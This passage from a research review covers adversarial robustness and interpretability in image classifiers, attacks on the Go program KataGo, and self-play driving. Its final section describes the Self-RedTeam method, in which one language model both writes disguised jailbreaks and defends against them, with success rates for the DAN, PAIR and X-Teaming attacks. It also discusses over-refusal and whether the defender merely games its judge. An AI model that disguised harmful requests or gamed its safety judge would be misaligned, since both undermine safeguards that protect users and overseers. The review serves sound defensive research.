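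Ross and Doshi-Velez also report that the penalty made gradients much more interpretable than adversarial training did. They judged this by looking at the gradients and make no quantitative claim. Their user study left out adversarially trained networks, and they concede that verifying the difference would take a larger study that includes them. Their single-step attack is weak by later standards, so PGD training might have done better in the same comparison.

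### Whether a clear map is accurate

Some methods produce sharp maps that have little to do with the network's decision. Kim and colleagues mention Guided Backpropagation, which modifies the gradient calculation to sharpen the map. Other researchers later proved that it partly reconstructs the input image. Such failures led researchers to devise sanity checks. A map should change if someone scrambles the network's weights or the labels in its training data, and it should stay the same if a uniform shift in brightness makes no difference to the network. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) note in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* that several popular methods, including Guided Backpropagation, fail checks like these. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues add that with most interpretability methods, a small change to the image can change the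 explanation.

The raw gradient gives the exact effect of very small changes to single input values, which isn't always what people want to know. For example, a network might hardly react to a slight brightening of a dog's ear but still depend on the ear being there.

Removal tests address this second kind of importance. Kim and colleagues ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by saliency, replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with a constant, and trained new networks on the altered images. They trained new networks because the original might fail on altered images simply from never having been trained on any. If the highest-ranked pixels are important, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing random pixels. They also tested removing the lowest-ranked pixels, which should reduce accuracy less than random removal.

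The maps did better in both tests as the attacker used in training got stronger, except that the raw gradients of networks trained against ℓ2 attacks didn't follow this pattern in the companion test. This is evidence that the clearer gradients are more than visually appealing. But it is limited because the new networks aren't the ones the maps describe. The tests show that the marked pixels carry information about the class, not that the original network used it.

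But ordinary accuracy fell almost steadily as the interpretability scores rose, with the same exception. The account based on non-robust features would predict this decline. Multiplying the gradient by the image gave better scores than the gradient alone, and Kim and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with more elaborate maps of this type to reduce the trade-off.

Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022), in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, ran a wider comparison of 12 ImageNet networks and nine ways of making maps. Two of their tests used boxes people had drawn around the main object to check whether a map picked it out. Adversarially trained networks did significantly better with the three gradient-based methods but not with the others. One of the others, GradCAM, which builds its map from the network's last convolutional layer, located objects better than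 the raw gradient on average (62% against 47%). Someone who only wants to locate the object can therefore use GradCAM on an ordinary network, because adversarial training would bring no clear improvement and would probably lower ordinary accuracy, which fell from 76.15% to 56.25% in the ResNet-50 they tested.

Tests that use object boxes can also penalise a faithful map. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map should highlight the water, which lies outside the box.

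Two tests that don't need bounding boxes gave opposite results. Deletion blanks out pixels, starting with the most salient, and a saliency map scores well if the network's confidence in its answer stays low along the way. Insertion adds pixels to a blank image in the same order, and a map scores well if confidence is high along the way. Adversarially trained networks consistently scored better on deletion, and ordinary networks consistently scored better on insertion. This is probably because the adversarially trained networks were less confident to begin with (0.56 on average, against 0.89 for ResNet-50). A network's average confidence correlated at 0.88 with its average deletion score, so Nourelahi and colleagues advise against using either test to compare networks that differ in confidence.

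They consider improved human performance on a task one of the most objective tests of a map, but found it too expensive to run for so many combinations. Kim and colleagues didn't test people either. Their results support the claim that gradients become more informative, but don't show whether people who see the gradients can better predict what the network will do.

### Training for readable gradients

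Noack and colleagues reversed the experiment by training networks to have readable gradients and then measuring their robustness. Their training objective rewards a network when its gradient for the correct class points in the same direction as a target map, and penalises large gradients. They took the target maps from another network, smoothed them with SmoothGrad and removed small values.

The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks on unaltered images and under 40-step PGD attacks. The adversarially trained network in the second row supplied the targets for the last row.

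| Training | Unaltered images | ℓ2 change of 80/255 | Each value by 4/255 | Each value by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.00% | 11.84% | 0.74% | 0.01% |
| Adversarial | 90.34% | 75.14% | 59.43% | 25.37% |
| Penalty on gradient size only | 85.41% | 58.96% | 32.27% | 2.51% |
| Matching scrambled maps | 85.70% | 58.20% | 29.19% | 1.87% |
| Matching maps from an ordinary network | 84.39% | 53.84% | 28.00% | 1.84% |
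| Matching maps from the adversarially trained network | 85.69% | 63.71% | 46.64% | 14.25% |

Scrambled maps contain the same values as the real ones in random positions, so they show how much robustness comes from shrinking the gradient alone. Under changes of 4/255, they account for well over half of the gain over ordinary training. The unscrambled maps add another 17 points, so the arrangement of the values matters too. Noack and colleagues also scrambled the targets by degrees in an experiment on handwritten digits. Robustness fell as the scrambling increased, even though the gradients were getting smaller.

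The useful maps came from a robust network, which may have passed on its robustness along with its readability. Noack and colleagues respond that smoothing the maps usually increased the benefit, and that on digits the new network sometimes beat its source (41.22% against 32.07% when the attacker could change each value by 0.25). But on CIFAR-10, smoothed maps from an ordinary network did no better than scrambled maps. That comparison may be somewhat unfair, since they tuned the settings for the robust network's maps and reused them elsewhere. Even so, the method needs an adversarially trained network to start from, and they don't offer it as a practical defence.

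*On Saliency Maps and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that, on four image datasets, using each image's saliency map to imitate adversarial training improved robustness, and finer maps improved it more.

### Superposition as a common cause

Researchers have recently looked inside networks for a common cause of their being fragile and hard to explain. A layer can represent a feature, such as "wheel" or "fur", as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap, which researchers call superposition. This works because most features are absent from most images, which keeps the interference small enough for the network to suppress.

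An attacker can make the interference large. Suppose the "wheel" direction overlaps with 50 other features by 0.1 each. Raising one of those features by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "wheel", but raising all 50 adds 0.5, and the network may detect a wheel that isn't there. Superposition also makes neurons hard to interpret, because each one helps represent several unrelated features. A network with less superposition should be both more robust and easier to interpret.

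Gorton and Lewis tested how superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, relates to vulnerability to attack. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Nobody can yet control superposition in a full-sized network, so for ResNet-18 image classifiers they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. It reconstructed the activity of more robust classifiers more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

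That sign is indirect, and the causal evidence comes only from the small networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which studied small networks and vision transformers, concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, similarly distinguishes between results in models with known features and proxy measurements in trained networks.

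Elimadi connects superposition with the older account of non-robust features. He gave the same kind of small network 30 strong features, with values up to 6, and 70 weak ones, with values up to 0.2. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. The set-up divides strong features from weak ones more neatly than real images do, and it makes this outcome likely because the attacker's budget is roughly 1, several times the largest value a weak feature can have.

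*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest counter-evidence. It estimates how many features a layer effectively uses from how activity is spread across a sparse autoencoder's features. PGD training reduced this number on hard tasks or in small networks, by up to 60% with ten classes. It increased the number on easy tasks with capacity to spare, up to doubling it with two classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features while late layers gained up to four times as many.

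Adversarial training did not reduce the number of features in every case, so having fewer features cannot explain why robust networks in general would be easier to read. Bereska and colleagues suggest that training may replace unreadable shortcuts with richer, more human-like features, or that networks become more readable only where the count falls. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, a harder task than CIFAR-10, which could explain part of the disagreement. The two teams also measured different things, and both measures depend on how well the autoencoder recovers a network's real features.

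### A first test in a language model

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) later tried the idea on GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model. Elimadi continued the model's training on a billion tokens of text, once in the ordinary way and once with a ten-step PGD attack. The attack altered the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. It raised the ordinary model's loss by 1.642 and the most robust model's by 0.362.

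He then examined how both models complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer should be "Anna". Both did this almost perfectly. Using a sparse autoencoder, he found 1,196 features active at the relevant words in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the ordinary one.

A model with fewer active features does not necessarily have a simpler mechanism, so Elimadi also searched for the circuit behind the behaviour. This is a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections that reproduces its preference for the right name when the other connections receive misleading input. To recover 70% of the preference, the ordinary model needed 512 connections and the robust model needed 1,000. At 85%, both needed 1,000. At 90%, the robust model still needed 1,000 while the ordinary model needed 4,000, and at 95% they needed 2,000 and 16,000 respectively.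 The robust model's advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust models that met his criteria and with a second body of text.

A circuit of 2,000 connections is still a lot for a person to follow, and Elimadi didn't test whether anyone understood the robust model better. Making the model robust also lowered its score on another task, choosing a later year than the one given, from 0.671 to 0.442. The attacks he tested could change embeddings continuously, while someone writing a jailbreak or a prompt injection has to choose actual words.

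## Self-play in games and driving

An opponent in Go can only place a stone or pass, not alter pixels or embeddings, so to beat a stronger program it has to steer the game into positions that the program evaluates incorrectly. Go programs also learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent in every training game. Self-play should therefore be at least as likely to make models robust in Go as in any other domain.

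### The self-play loop

KataGo, a free Go program that David Wu first released in 2019, learns in much the same way as DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, chess and shogi. Given a board position, its neural network assigns a probability to each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. The program then searches ahead along the more promising sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the positions they reach, and spends more effort on moves that turn out well. Researchers measure this effort in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves.

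In training, the current network uses this search to play both sides of a game. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 5%, but the search finds that the move captures a group of stones and devotes 60% of its visits to that move. The training step then pushes the 5% towards 60%, and pushes the network's estimate of winning towards the game's actual result. Each updated network plays the next batch of games. The search usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess, so imitating the search improves the network, which in turn improves the next search.

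### Averaging over past opponents

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is one remedy for the endless cycling in rock-paper-scissors. The learner responds to the average of all moves played so far instead of the last move.

Suppose the learner starts with rock and settles ties by choosing the move that beats its previous one. It plays paper next, because paper beats rock. The record is then half rock and half paper, and paper still does best against that mixture, so the learner plays paper again. With one rock and two papers on record, paper and scissors score equally well, and the tie rule picks scissors. The learner plays scissors for three rounds in all, then rock for three, then paper for three, and keeps repeating that cycle. After 12 rounds the record holds four rocks, five papers and three scissors. An opponent who plays paper against those frequencies wins 4/12 of the time and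 loses 3/12, for an average gain of 1/12 per round. After 1,200 rounds, the most an opponent can gain is 1/1,200 per round.

The learner's current move still cycles and is as easy to beat as ever, and only the average of its moves over time becomes safe. A developer who relies on fictitious play therefore has to deploy a mixture of all the past versions, or a model that imitates that mixture, rather than the newest version alone.

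Another remedy is to keep a population of strategies and train each new one against the best mixture of the existing ones. If the population contains only rock, the first new strategy is paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is to play paper every time, so the next new strategy is scissors. The best mixture of all three is to play each a third of the time, which is the Nash equilibrium. The process then stops because no new strategy can beat that mixture.

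A population of three strategies can cover all of rock-paper-scissors, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a population can contain only the strategies that training has found. Some researchers had argued, however, that circular relationships, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger. This was a reason to think that Go might not need such a population.

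### The attackers that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against KataGo's strongest network of the time. Their method resembles self-play, except that the attacker plays a fixed copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The attacker runs KataGo's network to predict replies when it searches ahead, but has no access to the network's weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little, so the team started it against an early version of KataGo and, as it began to win, moved it on to later versions and then to versions with more search.

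The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the attacker was then ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was using. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. It lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule against early passing.

The team then trained a new attacker against the patched program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, and then captures the whole ring. The attack worked with or without the patch. Unpatched KataGo lost all 1,000 games when it played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, where it is much stronger than any human. The attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games at ten million.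 More search helps but isn't a practical defence, because at ten million visits KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The attacker plays Go poorly enough that amateurs beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. These results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, at a level of skill where such cycles were expected to have faded.

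Other programs have the same weakness. Without any retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it was predicting their moves as if they were KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, did much better after studying the attacker's games, winning over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

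### Why self-play missed these positions

In the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Wu suggested why KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. A group survives as long as it touches at least one empty point, called a liberty. KataGo's network was convolutional, which means that in each layer a point on the board receives information only from its neighbours. To count the liberties of a long chain, such a network can pass running totals from stone to stone. This works for a chain with branches, but if the chain closes into a ring, the totals may travel round it and include the same liberties two or three times, making the group look much safer than it is. In Wu's tests, breaking the ring while keeping the surrounding fight similar removed the misjudgement.

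Wu estimated that large rings of this kind, where the group isn't already safe for other reasons, occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. A faulty counting method that works in all other games rarely makes the network lose, so training does little to correct it.

Self-play also tends to keep such positions rare. Both sides use the same network, so if it overrates a ring, one side has no reason to avoid building it and the other has no reason to try to capture it. The mistake appears only if someone plays moves that both copies consider bad, which a weaker or merely different opponent might do but a copy seldom will. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, had already listed unusual shapes as a known weakness. Its example was a classical Go problem whose strange shapes made the programs of the time miss many of the key moves.

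Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether convolution caused the error. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network in which every point can exchange information directly with every other. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original ring attacker, which had never played this program, still beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version retrained against it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Convolution may make the error easier to learn, but it isn't the only cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training another likely candidate, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

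### Defences and fresh attackers

In December 2022, Wu set 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games to start from hand-written positions that contained a ring. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variants. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and a network from May 2023 beat it in all 50 games with 32 visits per move. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against that network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings but in a slightly different way.

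Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks from the same programme and also tried repeated adversarial training. In each round, the defender trained by playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. After nine rounds, they tested the defender against the last attacker and against a new one that had never played the earlier defenders. The table gives their results, except for the 27% figure, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary.

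| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | New "gift" attacker | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 network | Another retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
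| Same defender | New ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same defender | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence failed against at least one new attacker while the defender was playing at or above top human level. The attacks also used fairly little computation. The new ring attacker used less than 5% as much as the nine-round defender, and the last attacker of the series used 26%.

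The defences did help. At 4,096 visits, the new attacker won only 4% of games against the nine-round defender, and further training didn't help it. The original attacker had won 97% against unprotected KataGo with the same amount of search. The trained defender is therefore the better choice for someone who can run a lot of search and faces an attacker with limited resources. A more persistent attacker can do better, as the 42% in the table shows.

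The final defender in the nine-round experiment beat all the earlier attackers but lost to new variations on the ring, so cycling doesn't explain these failures. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* had predicted that KataGo would learn to defend against rings in one corner, forget this when the attacker moved to another corner, and keep going round the board forever. But the defender's training data still included games from every earlier round, much as in fictitious play. People find the new variations subtle and no harder to defend against than the original, but the network apparently learned each one more or less separately, so training on past attackers didn't help much against new ones.

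Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, points out that the ring can be large or small, the stones inside it can be safe or dying, and other groups can be racing to capture it, in any combination. An attacker that finds one weakness has no incentive to find the others, so each round of training repairs only one or two. Speed is another obstacle, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them.

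The gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions makes this disastrous. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the version of the rule. The rule almost never affects the right move, and the same shape is usually harmless, so self-play again provided very few examples of positions where it matters.

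Tseng and colleagues suggest developing attack methods that need less compute, which would supply a much wider range of attacks, and training methods built on populations or on approximating an equilibrium. Methods that approximate an equilibrium have beaten professionals at poker and scaled to Stratego. Wang and colleagues also expect that populations may be more robust than plain self-play, though they would take more compute.

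### KataGo in 2026

KataGo is still being trained, and volunteers had contributed more than 95 million self-play games by July 2026, according to its website. KataGo's *Extra Networks* mentions that work on blind spots continued through 2025. In the summer of 2026 the project released a transformer network. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, the network misreads complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2026 networks against a newly trained attacker, and the 2024 result gives little reason to expect a transformer alone to fix the problem.

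Two events that year show the difference between ordinary strength and robustness. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1, taking the last two games with a two-stone head start. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Shin won the deciding game by avoiding fights and holding on to territory. Before the match, few people in the Go world expected a human to win, even with the extra stones. In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by playing chaotically, as if they hardly knew the game, even after giving the program nine stones. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports the remark, which is an expert's opinion and not a test of a particular network, though it matches what Pelrine achieved against an earlier network.

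### Driving policies trained by self-play

The most favourable evidence for self-play outside board games comes from simulated driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported in 2025 on Gigaflow, a simulator in which vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians learn by interacting with each other. These road users share a single policy (a network that chooses actions), and its input settings make some behave differently from others. The policy learned without examples of human driving. In a long test, it averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a vehicle collided or left the road, according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026).

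*TerraZero* (2026) explains that self-play suits driving because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy, and harder situations arise without anyone having to design them. Gigaflow also randomized the simulation's conditions, which helps the policy handle changes that weren't in its training.

However, the same policy drove all the traffic in the 3-million-kilometre test, so the figure mostly measures how well the policy drives among copies of itself. KataGo also looked very strong in games against its own versions until someone trained an attacker to beat it. Few real drivers want a crash, so deliberate attackers may be less of a danger than people who drive differently from the policy. For example, copies of a policy could learn that the car on the left always gives way at a narrow gap. This would work in training but could cause an accident with a human driver who expects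 something else.

*SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main challenges in putting self-play drivers on real roads. To reduce it, the method rewards the policy for actions to which a separate model, trained on human driving, assigns a high probability. Another method, HR-PPO, adds a small amount of recorded human driving to the training. *TerraZero* objects that such data keeps self-play from exploring beyond what was recorded. This suggests some tension between keeping the policy close to human driving and letting it explore, since exploration lets self-play find situations that are missing from human data.

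The simulation is also simpler than real streets. Gigaflow used only artificial maps, and its pedestrians followed the same physics as its cars, according to *SHRED* (2026). Until recently, self-play drivers received lists of nearby objects and lanes instead of camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to images.

Gigaflow's performance has also been hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tried to reproduce it with different software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu, but fell short. The team made major changes to the training process, so the shortfall casts only limited doubt on the original result.

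Some researchers replace the ordinary traffic with a teacher that proposes difficult situations. *Pictura* (Yin et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which this made driving policies more robust in rare situations. The teacher has to propose situations that the driver could in principle survive, since the driver learns nothing from an unavoidable crash. This is closer to deliberate red-teaming, and it addresses the weakness seen in Go, where neither copy had an incentive to reach the positions that mattered.

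### When an attacker removes options

Self-play also usually assumes that an agent will have the same actions in use as in training. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) studied an attacker that removes some of them, as a broken motor or withdrawn software service might. One learning agent plays both sides of a small poker game, but the attacker can remove one of the first player's options at each decision. The attacker adjusts its choices to make that player lose more, while the player keeps training under the restrictions.

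The trained attacker's removals did far more harm than random ones. In the largest game, which has 5,531 distinct situations where the first player might have to act, that player averaged −0.09 per hand without interference, −0.63 with random removals and −3.00 against the attacker. To check that the attacker wasn't just removing more, Kujur used a smaller game and restricted as many situations at random as the attacker did. The averages were −1.03 with random removals and −2.32 with the attacker's.

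Kujur also concludes that self-play makes the damage worse, but the experiment in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, doesn't establish this. The restricted player averaged −0.975 ± 0.09 when its opponent kept learning and −0.841 ± 0.36 when the opponent was a frozen copy, so the ranges overlap.

Results from Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, fit the idea better. Imposing the restrictions on a normally trained player reduced its average from +0.05 to −0.58, and further training under the restrictions reduced it to −2.65. The second drop plausibly occurred because the opponent was also training and learned to exploit the missing options, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Removing options at random during training helped a little at best, with an average of −1.82 against −2.45 and overlapping margins of error.

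### What self-play does for explainability

Self-play rewards only winning, so the strategies it produces come without explanations. The best-known example of a puzzling machine move is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that almost all the commentators said no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game.

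KataGo reports its estimated chance of winning, which many players use to study their games. Wang and colleagues found that against the ring attacker, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often dropped only one move before KataGo lost the ring. A person using this estimate to supervise the program would have had no reason to step in.

The attacker also helped researchers explain the mistake. Its strategy was simple enough for Pelrine to learn from game records, and Wu could then edit positions to find which feature confused the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. The clear differences began at layer 26 and were concentrated in a few of its channels. Training on ring positions changed the activity of those channels in a similar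 way, which suggests that they are involved in the mistake. This only partly explains one fault, and the team had to know about the fault before they could look for an explanation.

Researchers have had some success extracting strategies as well as faults. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, developed a method for finding chess concepts in AlphaZero's network that may go beyond what human players know. They gave four top grandmasters prototype positions for each concept, in which a player has to apply the concept to find the right move, and all four got better at solving them.

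This suggests that people can learn from a system trained entirely by self-play. But the explanations came from separate research after training, and the pupils were four top grandmasters, so the results don't show how well ordinary players would do. The grandmasters' improvement is evidence that the concepts can be taught, but it doesn't establish whether AlphaZero relies on them when it chooses a move.

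## Red-teaming as a game between two language models

Developers have usually made language models safer by finding failures and then patching them. Perez and colleagues' question-writer and the attacks that Ganguli and colleagues released both supply such failures. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in which developers train an attacker against a fixed defender, train the defender on the resulting attacks, and repeat both steps until the results stop improving.

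In this loop, each side trains against a fixed opponent, which weakens the training. The defender can't respond while the attacker trains, so an attacker that finds one successful trick can keep repeating it instead of finding others. The defender then trains on attacks fitted to its earlier version. Because these attacks don't change, it can learn to recognise their wording rather than the underlying request.

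Several teams have therefore tried to make the attacker and the defender adapt to each other during training. In Self-RedTeam, by Liu and colleagues, one language model plays both roles and learns from both in every training step.

### One round of Self-RedTeam

A round starts with a seed request from WildJailbreak, a public dataset. Half the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, and half only look harmful, such as a request for a program that reads public government files. The model first acts as the attacker and rewrites the seed to make a harmful request look more innocent or a harmless one look more suspicious. The same model then gets the defender's instructions and answers the rewritten request. It reasons before each move, and this reasoning is hidden from the other role because a defender that could read the attacker's plan would know whether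 the original request was harmful.

A separate model, WildGuard, acts as judge and decides whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender wins or loses an amount h for harm and an amount r for refusal:

| Rewritten request | Defender's reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | h − r |
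| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − r |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | h + r |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − r |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −h + r |

The attacker receives the negative of the defender's reward. If every seed were harmful, the defender could always earn the top reward by refusing everything. Including harmless seeds lowers the reward for that strategy.

The attacker could also undermine the training by turning harmful seeds into harmless questions or the reverse. It therefore gets an extra reward when the judge puts the rewritten request in the same class as the seed, and a penalty when it doesn't. Only half the seeds go through the attacker. The defender gets the rest unchanged, so it also trains on plain requests.

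### Training one network on opposite rewards

Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earn more than the average reward more likely, and other outputs less likely. When two opposed roles share one network, the algorithm's choice of average matters.

Suppose a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and the defender wins nine rounds out of ten. The average over both roles is 0, so nearly every defence looks good and nearly every attack looks bad, however clever it was. Self-RedTeam instead takes each reward, subtracts the average for that role, and divides by that role's standard deviation. The attacker's average is −0.8 and its standard deviation 0.6, so a losing attack counts as −0.33 and a rare winning one as +3. For the defender, a success counts as +0.33 and a failure as −3. Each unusual round therefore influences training more than a typical one. Liu and colleagues found this step critical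 for a single model to learn both roles.

The game rewards safety but not good conversation. Self-play alone cut the open model Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 36.9% to 21.0%. Liu and colleagues therefore mixed in supervised training on 30,000 harmless or general requests. The original model had written the answers and the reasoning that might have led to them. This raised the score to 38.1%, but it also made the model easier to attack than it was after self-play alone.

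### What self-play added

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-14B. The three attack columns show the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply, on three public sets of disguised requests. The next column shows how often the model answered harmless requests written to look suspicious.

| Training | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
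| None beyond the original | 16.9% | 74.2% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, with supervised data | 12.2% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with supervised data | 8.0% | 37.2% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |
| Self-play alone | 5.4% | 27.2% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Self-play alone, without hidden reasoning | 4.7% | 30.8% | 8.2% | 94.8% | 37.7% |

When both methods used supervised data, self-play clearly beat defender-only training on two of the three sets and matched it on DAN, a collection of prompts that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. The advantage was smaller on other models. On WildGuardTest, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B was 17.9% with self-play and 20.2% with defender-only training. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 9.4% and 10.2%. On the jailbreaks in another benchmark, HarmBench, self-play did very slightly worse than defender-only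 training for both models.

The comparison also favours self-play because only the self-play model trained on disguised requests. The training prompts are all plain requests, and defender-only training has no attacker to rewrite them. Some of the gap may therefore come from training on disguised requests at all, rather than from training against an attacker that adapts.

The last row of the table shows that, without hidden reasoning or supervised data, the 14B model resisted attacks better than the full version and kept nearly all of its AlpacaEval score. This suggests the drop in conversational quality came largely from making an ordinary chat model reason in a fixed format. Hidden reasoning helped Llama 3.1 8B much more. In self-play without supervised data, that model answered 85.2% of the suspicious-looking harmless requests with hidden reasoning and 52.8% without it.

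Liu and colleagues also tested the full method against attacks that adapt to the defender's replies. PAIR, in which a language model keeps revising its prompt after reading the replies, succeeded on 10.8% of test cases against the 14B model, down from 21.8%. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns of conversation, still succeeded on 66% of 50 harmful requests, down from 76%, a difference of five requests. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so the defender gets no practice at noticing when a conversation drifts towards harm. These tests have no defender-only baseline, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from co-training.

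### Variety, over-refusal and cost

There is stronger evidence that training the defender alongside the attacker keeps the attacks varied. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed defender and another through self-play, then had GPT-4o sort about 250 attacks from each into 35 known tactics. The attacker with the fixed defender used a single tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed context, in 86.3% of its attacks. The self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its attacks. Measured by entropy, its attacks were as varied as an even mix of 4.6 tactics, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker. The attacker with the fixed defender also followed its instructions less closely as training went on. Late in training, only about 60% of its rewrites were still in the same class as their seeds, and it kept producing variants of the same few topics whatever the seed was about.

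Over-refusal was mild in the Qwen models and worse in Llama, which went from answering 98.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests to answering 93.6%. On the same test, a Llama model whose safety training had been removed fell further, from 99.2% to 80.6%. Other defences can cause far more over-refusal. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations instead of its input, left Llama with very low attack success rates, but the model then answered only 0.4% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal.

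Self-play took 44–48% longer than defender-only training because the attacker generates new prompts during training. On Llama, a self-play run took 2 hours 43 minutes on four high-end chips, compared with 1 hour 51 minutes for defender-only training. With supervised data added, the two methods took about the same time on Llama, and self-play took 24 minutes longer on Qwen2.5-7B.

### Whether the model just learned to please its judge

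A defender rewarded by WildGuard might learn to score well with WildGuard without becoming safer. Liu and colleagues offer three arguments against this. First, they retrained the 7B model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. The attack success rate on WildGuardTest fell to 15.6%, lower than the 17.9% when WildGuard was also the training judge. Second, their tests with adaptive attacks used still other judges and also showed gains. Third, the model improved on four benchmarks that have their own labels for which prompts are harmful.

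The first two arguments make it unlikely that the defender only exploits quirks of one classifier. The third is weaker because the labels only show whether a prompt is harmful, and a classifier is still needed to evaluate the reply. None of them rules out errors that all the judges make.

### Whether the attacker has to keep learning

Two other teams use separate models for attacker and defender, partly because they think opposite goals interfere with each other in a single set of weights. They also train a defender against an attacker that disguises requests but doesn't improve, which is the comparison missing from Self-RedTeam.

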